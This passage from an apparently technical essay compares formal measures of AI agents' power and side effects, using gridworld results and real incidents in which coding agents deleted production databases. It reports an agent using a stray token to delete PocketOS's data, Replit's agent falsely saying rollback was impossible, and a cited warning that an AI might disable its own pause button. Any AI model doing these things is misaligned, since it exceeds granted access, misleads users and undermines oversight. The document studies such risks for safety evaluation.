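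In a gridworld test of the 2025 version, a locked door blocked a person's way. In all five training runs, the AI learned to fetch the key, open the door and step aside, without knowing where the person wanted to go. This is encouraging, but the environment had one person and few possible goals. The 2026 paper leaves estimation at larger scales to future work.

With more people, someone has to decide how to combine their scores. Apart from an adjustment for changes over time, the 2025 rule is:

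total = −(the sum, over all people, of 2^(−power))

Two employees with 1 bit each have a total of −1. If one falls to 0 bits, the total is below −1 however much the other gains. A plain sum of bits would instead be higher for one employee with 20 bits and another with none than for two with 1 bit each. An evaluator who reports only a total is therefore making a judgment about whose losses matter.

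### Helping one person at another's expense

Yang and colleagues measured what happens to a bystander when an assistant helps a user. They generated 400 small gridworlds and trained assistants either to raise the user's effective empowerment or to infer and serve the user's goal. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

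| What the assistant can do | Raises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two assistants in the last row have the same abilities, but one harms the bystander more than three times as often. The results therefore depend on how an assistant behaves as well as what it can do. A measure of efficacy should instead use the largest change the assistant could make to the bystander's options, whether it increases or reduces them.

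The comparison with a random assistant also affects the results. In some layouts, boxes trap the bystander in a corner and the trained assistant leaves the boxes in place. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes move a box by chance. If the baseline were an assistant that does nothing, leaving the boxes in place would count as no change.

When Yang and colleagues trained an assistant on the plain sum of the user's and bystander's empowerment, the bystander gained in 52% of the layouts where the original assistant had caused a loss. However, the user earned less reward. The researchers point out that no way of weighting the two people is obviously correct.

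In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and Suo (2022) calculate POWER for a simulated human and an AI that move through the same maze with unrelated goals. The human first learns the best policy for each goal without a trained AI present. The researchers then freeze these policies and let the AI learn the best response to each. The table gives the correlation between the human's and the AI's POWER scores over all combinations of positions. A negative value means positions that are good for one tend to be bad for the other.

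| Discount rate | They can share a cell | They block each other |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| γ = 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Blocking reduces conflict between short-sighted agents, because both do better by keeping apart, but increases it between far-sighted ones. The AI's POWER is highest where it can trap the human in a dead-end corridor. This advantage appeared fairly suddenly as γ rose above 0.9.

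The negative correlations without blocking are harder to interpret. Each goal assigns a random reward to every combination of the two positions, so the AI's position affects the human's reward even though the AI can't block the human. If the human's goals concerned only their own position, the AI's position would make no difference to the human's POWER in that column.

Freezing the human's policies also biases the results in the AI's favour, because the AI can learn exactly how the human will act while the human never adapts. The people in Yang and colleagues' gridworlds don't adapt either. Real colleagues might find another meeting room or complain to the manager, so holding their behaviour fixed can overstate the agent's influence. Fixed behaviour can also understate that influence, because real colleagues might come to rely on the assistant, as in Oberman's model.

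### Which changes are welcome

Suppose an employee asks the agent to remove the employee's permission to delete the database, as a precaution against mistakes. If the employee never makes mistakes, their power falls from 1.585 bits to 1 bit, just as it would if the agent had removed the permission against their will. A model that includes mistakes might count the precaution as a gain, but the evaluator would need to know how often this employee makes mistakes.

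An increase in people's power can be unwelcome too. Heitzig and Potham warn that their AI might give people false beliefs about one another if that raised people's total power. They also warn that it might disable its own pause button if it estimated that it was useful enough.

Researchers disagree, even in familiar cases, about whether relying on technology disempowers people. Oberman describes someone who gets driving directions from an assistant for a year, stops checking them and can no longer find the way alone. Oberman counts this growing reliance as a loss of power, even though the person's goals haven't changed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants, does not count deskilling by technology as a loss in itself. It focuses on whether people still act on their own values, and treats an AI that substitutes its own value judgements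 for theirs as a threat to that, however good its intentions.

An evaluator could ask people beforehand which abilities they want to keep, such as restoring a file or finding a route without help, and later test those abilities with the agent switched off. This may be a better test than asking people whether they approve of the agent, because in Oberman's model, pursuing approval leads the adviser to make people rely on it.

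## Applying the measures to a coding agent that deletes a production database

Most tests of these measures have used small artificial environments, but coding agents have now destroyed several real databases. In the best-known case, in July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a user's production data, the live data a business runs on. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told the user, Lemkin, a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data anyway.

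A later case is better documented because both the customer and the hosting company described it in detail. On 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Railway hosted the data.

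### What happened at PocketOS

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Crane reports that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it encountered a credential that didn't match. It looked for another and found an API token, which works like a password for software, in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could do anything else. The agent used it to send Railway one command, which deleted the storage volume that held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups.

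When Crane asked why, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for an error whether or not the explanation is true.

The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. PocketOS restored it, but when customers arrived on Saturday morning to collect cars, the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the missing data.

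The data could in fact be recovered. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) explains that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026, for ABC News) reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, getting involved. Crane and Cooper both confirm this. By then about two days had passed since the deletion. Tom's Hardware (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

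Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full access. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, lists tokens limited to a single workspace or project, but concedes that the process for creating tokens made the broadest kind easiest to choose.

Railway's website already let users undo a deletion for 48 hours, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since given the API the same 48-hour delay and now delays the deletion of backups too. It also promised to review how users choose a token's scope. The main change therefore made the agent's command reversible but did not stop an agent with such a token from sending it.

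In another incident, in February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code ran a command that destroyed an online course platform, including two and a half years of students' work. Grigorev (2026), in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, describes how Amazon's cloud service, AWS, restored the data after 24 hours from a copy that Grigorev couldn't see. Grigorev then removed the agents' permission to run infrastructure commands, and now reviews every plan and carries out every destructive action by hand.

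### What an evaluator would have to supply

An evaluator scoring the PocketOS agent the day before the deletion would have needed a list of states, a list of actions, a baseline, a horizon and a decision about who counts as able to undo damage.

A natural list of states would have covered the files and databases in staging, where the agent was working, but not the production database, so no measure could have registered its loss. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix has the same weakness. Staging has boundaries and someone can reset it, so it resembles their simulated environments, where even comprehensive control is graded only E.3. That grade assumes the boundaries hold, but the token allowed the agent to cross them.

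Whether an undo counts as exact also depends on how much detail the list of states includes. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, the documented way to undo a Git commit (a saved change to code) restored the files and the branch but lost the record of an unfinished merge. That undo is exact only if the list leaves out unfinished merges.

A list of the agent's tools would probably not have included "delete the production volume". The agent deleted the volume with curl, a general command for sending web requests, so its possible actions depended on which credentials were in the files it could read. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that impact measures are hard to apply to advanced agents because the measures need observable states, and open-ended environments can't be fully observed. The available actions at PocketOS were just as hard to observe, since Crane had the token but didn't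 know what actions it allowed.

If the agent had done nothing, the database would have survived and customers would have kept making bookings over the weekend. The inaction baseline on Sunday is therefore Friday's database plus two days of bookings. Restoring Friday's data recovers only the starting state, so an evaluator who uses the inaction baseline should count some loss even after a perfect restoration.

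The reachability result depends most on the horizon and on who is assumed able to undo the damage. The next table uses a model with only two states, live and deleted, so the relative reachability penalty for deletion is half the loss in reachability of the live state.

| Who can undo the deletion | Time needed | Penalty, no discounting | Penalty, γᵣ = 0.99 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent or PocketOS's staff | Never | 0.5 | 0.5 |
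| Railway's staff, timed from the deletion | 48 hours | 0 | 0.19 |
| Railway's staff, timed from Cooper's involvement | 30 minutes | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Anyone with the token, under Railway's new rules | A few minutes | 0 | Below 0.001 |

The same command therefore gets either the highest penalty possible in this model or none. PocketOS's staff could reach the three-month-old copy both before and after the deletion. If the evaluator adds that copy as a third state, the penalty calculated for the staff falls from 0.5 to 0.33, even though the missing bookings are no easier to recover.

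Railway's new delay reduces the agent's own penalty from 0.5 to almost 0. With a one-step undo and γ = 0.9, its attainable utility penalty falls from 9.9 to 1.8. POWER and empowerment in the live state stay at 2/3 and 1 bit because the agent can still choose between the same two outcomes, so neither measure reflects the improvement.

A penalty of 0 for a deletion that Railway could reverse is also hard to accept, given what happened to the rental businesses on Saturday. Discounting accounts for some of the harm, but Krakovna and colleagues note that it covers only the time a recovery takes, not other costs. Grigorev, for example, had to buy a support plan that added about 10% to the platform's cloud bill.

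In all three incidents, someone at first doubted that the data could be recovered. The Replit agent said a rollback was impossible, Grigorev's console showed no backups, and Crane waited more than a day for an answer. Reachability assumes the best possible policy, so it would count a backup that nobody at the company knows about. Waghmare and Sufi's stricter test doesn't allow help from another person, so the PocketOS deletion would have been at best "hard to recover", whatever Railway had stored.

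### The same structure with different stakes

Abdelwahab says that people know the difference between production and staging even when the API treats them the same. The formal measures also do not distinguish between them unless an evaluator adds that distinction.

Suppose two file stores have identical transition tables, but X means that the customer database is gone in one and that a scratch folder is gone in the other. Reachability depends only on which states lead to which, and empowerment only on the probabilities of the outcomes, so both measures are the same for the two stores. POWER and attainable utility also depend on rewards, but they too are the same if the evaluator draws every state's reward from the same distribution or sets one auxiliary goal for each state. In both stores, the administrator in N has a POWER of 3/4, a relative reachability score of 0.63, an attainable utility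 score of 18 and an empowerment of 1.585 bits.

Krakovna and colleagues give a general formula for penalties of this kind that shows where consequences could enter:

penalty = the sum, over all x, of wₓ × f(Vₓ(baseline state) − Vₓ(current state))

Here x is something of possible value, such as a state to reach or a goal to pursue. Vₓ measures how well the agent could do at x, f determines whether gains count as well as losses, and wₓ is the weight given to x. Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, 1/|S|, which amounts to a judgement that every state matters equally.

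POWER has no separate weights, but an evaluator can use the reward distribution to weight one store more than another. If rewards range from 0 to 100 in the customer database's store and from 0 to 1 in the scratch folder's store, the administrator's POWER is 75 in the first and 0.75 in the second. The evaluator has to choose these ranges, because the transition table doesn't specify them.

A larger model would probably help to tell such deletions apart in many cases. Losing PocketOS's database affected rental businesses, their customers and the billing system, while losing a scratch folder would have affected nobody. In a model that included all of these, deleting the database would put more states out of reach. But the measures would still count how many states are lost, not how much each one matters. If the scratch folder controlled the colours of a thousand icons, deleting it could put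 more states out of reach than cancelling every car reservation in a small town.

Counting outcomes causes a further problem for empowerment. Krakovna and colleagues considered penalising an agent for reducing its own empowerment, but found that the penalty would miss some side effects, such as replacing one object with another, because the agent's empowerment could stay the same. Similarly, an agent that lost access to the customer database but gained access to an equally varied scratch database would lose no empowerment.

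### A hundred interchangeable drafts

How an evaluator divides the world into states can affect the scores more than the permission to delete does. Suppose the administrator can write any of 100 drafts instead of one, and can switch between any two in one step. The drafts differ only in the wording of a comment that nobody reads.

With N and X, there are now 102 outcomes, so the administrator's empowerment is log₂ 102 = 6.672 bits. Without permission to delete, it is log₂ 101 = 6.658 bits. The permission adds 0.014 bits, compared with 0.585 in the original file store. With uniform rewards, removing the permission lowers POWER from 102/103 to 101/102, a difference of less than 0.0001.

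The extra detail could instead be in the deleted state, as with the placeholder file's 99 names in the section on POWER. Suppose there is only one draft, but the delete command lets the agent leave behind an empty folder with any of 100 names, which it can later change. The next table compares the three stores, with relative reachability undiscounted.

| File store | Empowerment with and without permission to delete | POWER with and without permission to delete | Relative reachability penalty for deleting |
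|---|---|---|---|
| One draft, one deleted state | 1.585 and 1 | 0.750 and 0.667 | 0.67 |
| 100 drafts, one deleted state | 6.672 and 6.658 | 0.9903 and 0.9902 | 0.99 |
| One draft, 100 deleted states | 6.672 and 1 | 0.990 and 0.667 | 0.02 |

The company has one database to lose in every row. Permission to delete it adds almost nothing to the agent's empowerment in the second row and 5.67 bits in the third. The relative reachability penalty, by contrast, is close to its maximum in the second row, where most of the listed states are drafts, because deletion makes nearly all of them unreachable. It is close to zero in the third row, where most of the listed states are empty folders. The scaled AUP penalty, with one goal per state and γ = 0.9, is nearly the same as the relative reachability penalty, at 0.69, 0.99 and 0.02 for the three rows.

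Real systems have far more trivial variation than this. A log file changes state with every new line, and two otherwise identical databases can differ in thousands of timestamps. An evaluator who lists every distinguishable state would therefore mostly be listing differences that nobody cares about.

### The measures and the five tests

The table applies the five tests from the first section. For relative reachability and attainable utility, it uses the largest penalty among an agent's permitted actions.

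| Measure | Separates control from chance? | Reflects permissions? | Reflects skill? | Reflects consequences? | Can an evaluator estimate it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POWER | Yes | Yes, but each new option adds less | No | Only through the rewards | A lower bound, from sandbox runs |
| Policy-relative POWER | Yes | Yes, if the agent can use them | Yes | Only through the rewards | Probably, from sandbox runs |
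| Relative reachability | Yes, with a suitable baseline | Partly; losing the ability to revert raises the score | No | Only through weights | Only in small environments |
| Attainable utility | Yes, with a suitable baseline | Partly, for the same reason | Only if the values come from the real agent | Only through the auxiliary goals | Roughly, from paired sandbox runs |
| Empowerment | Yes | Yes, if the output is the system's state | No | Only through the choice of outputs | Exactly in small environments, otherwise a lower bound |
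| Effective empowerment | Not from recordings alone | Only those the agent uses | Partly; predictable skill can score 0 | Only through the choice of outputs | From recordings, but errors can look like control |
| A person's power | Yes, compared with having no agent | Yes, if they affect the person's goals | Only with a model of the real agent | Only through the list of goals | Only in gridworlds so far |

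Policy-relative POWER comes closest to passing all five, but its estimates depend on which goals the evaluator chooses. Effective empowerment is the only measure that researchers have estimated for language model agents, and *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* recommends pairing it with measures of task success and explicit safety checks.

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) notes that an incomplete search for the best set of policies gives only a lower bound on empowerment. A low estimate therefore can't show that an agent is safe to give unsupervised access to a database.

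### Grouping states

The most direct fix is to treat the hundred drafts as one state. The administrator's empowerment then returns to 1.585 bits and its POWER to 3/4, and the permission to delete is worth as much as before.

In recent work on people's power, Heitzig and Potham similarly represent a goal as a statement about the world that is true in a set of states. For example, "The draft is in place" could cover all 100 drafts. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also require that the sets not overlap, so that one can tell from the sequence of states which goal someone was pursuing.

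Software can't find the right groups from the transition table alone. A sensible rule is to group states only if each action leads from all of them to the same group, but putting every state into one group also satisfies this rule. A person must therefore first name a difference that matters. If the only difference they name is whether the database exists, the file store has two groups. The administrator has 1 bit of empowerment and the editor has 0, because edits no longer change the group.

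Groups can also hide harm. If the group were "the database exists", PocketOS would have counted as fully recovered as soon as it restored the three-month-old copy. An evaluator could avoid this by treating current and old data as separate outcomes, but only if they had thought of that distinction.

### Weighting outcomes

Weighting the states can produce the same result as grouping them, while keeping every state on the list. If N and X each have a weight of 1/3 and the 100 drafts share the remaining third, the undiscounted relative reachability penalty for deletion falls back from 0.99 to 0.67. The evaluator can then increase the weights of the states in which the customer database exists. The standard formula for empowerment does not include such weights, so the evaluator can fix it only by changing what counts as an outcome.

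Some systems for tool-using agents already use weights or grades of this kind, though they apply them to individual actions. For example, Kang and colleagues assign a loss to each imperfect way of undoing a tool call. When the system could block calls with low scores, Qwen3.5-27B, the strongest model in two of their three kinds of task, earned less reward in all three.

*L3M* (2026), which describes software for running agents, places effects in four tiers. One tier is for effects that the software can reverse for the agent but that outsiders may already have seen. A tool's tier depends on its least reversible effect, and the tool can't be declared more reversible than that. This rule is useful because a tool's own description may be unreliable. For 118 of 481 tools, the reversibility classes that Waghmare and Sufi derived from the tools' own hints differed from the pair's draft classes.

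Reversibility tiers still leave out severity, as Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge. Posting an unwanted comment and sending customers' records to a competitor may both be irreversible, so they would fall in the same tier.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP but allows any scoring function in place of Q-values. It also adjusts the weight of the penalty during use, which gives formal guarantees about how often violations occur. An evaluator could score the outcomes a company cares about instead of calculating optimal values for a huge environment. The guarantees wouldn't cover harms that the scoring function ignores.

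### A short list of consequential outcomes

An evaluator could also stop trying to list every state and score the agent on a few outcomes that matter:

score = the sum, over all listed outcomes i, of wᵢ × (pᵢ − bᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that outcome i happens when someone instructs the agent to bring it about, bᵢ is the probability that it happens without the agent, and wᵢ is a weight. For the file store, the list might contain a changed draft (weight 1), a database unavailable for a day (10) and a database lost for good (100). None of these would happen without the agent.

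| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Read-only | 0 |
| Editor | 1 |
| Administrator, if restoring a backup takes a day | 11 |
| Administrator that succeeds 80% of the time, no backup | 88.8 |
| Administrator, no backup | 111 |

These scores stay the same with 100 drafts, and they distinguish the editor from the administrator far more clearly than POWER or empowerment does. An editor doesn't score higher when it loses the ability to revert. The method is close to policy-relative POWER with one goal per outcome, so its main advantage is having few enough goals to test in a sandbox.

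The weights are the obvious weakness, because a reader who would give an outage more weight will reject the total. It would be better to publish each probability alongside the total. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want industry practitioners, safety researchers and governance bodies to refine their matrix together. The same groups could agree on outcomes and weights for each sector, which seems easier than agreeing on what "intermediate impact" means for every agent.

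A list of outcomes for PocketOS would almost certainly have included the loss of the production database, even though nobody had thought of the token. But testing would have revealed the danger only if the sandbox contained a copy of the token and a simulated Railway API that accepted it. If the testers had removed stray credentials beforehand, the agent might have scored 0 for that outcome.

The score also applies only when someone asks for the outcome, and nobody asked the PocketOS agent to delete anything. An evaluator would need to measure accidents separately by giving the agent ordinary work and counting how often each listed outcome occurs. If the agent completed 300 ordinary tasks without deleting the database, the true deletion rate could still be as high as about 1% per task, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that does 20 such tasks a day would delete the database about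 every five days.
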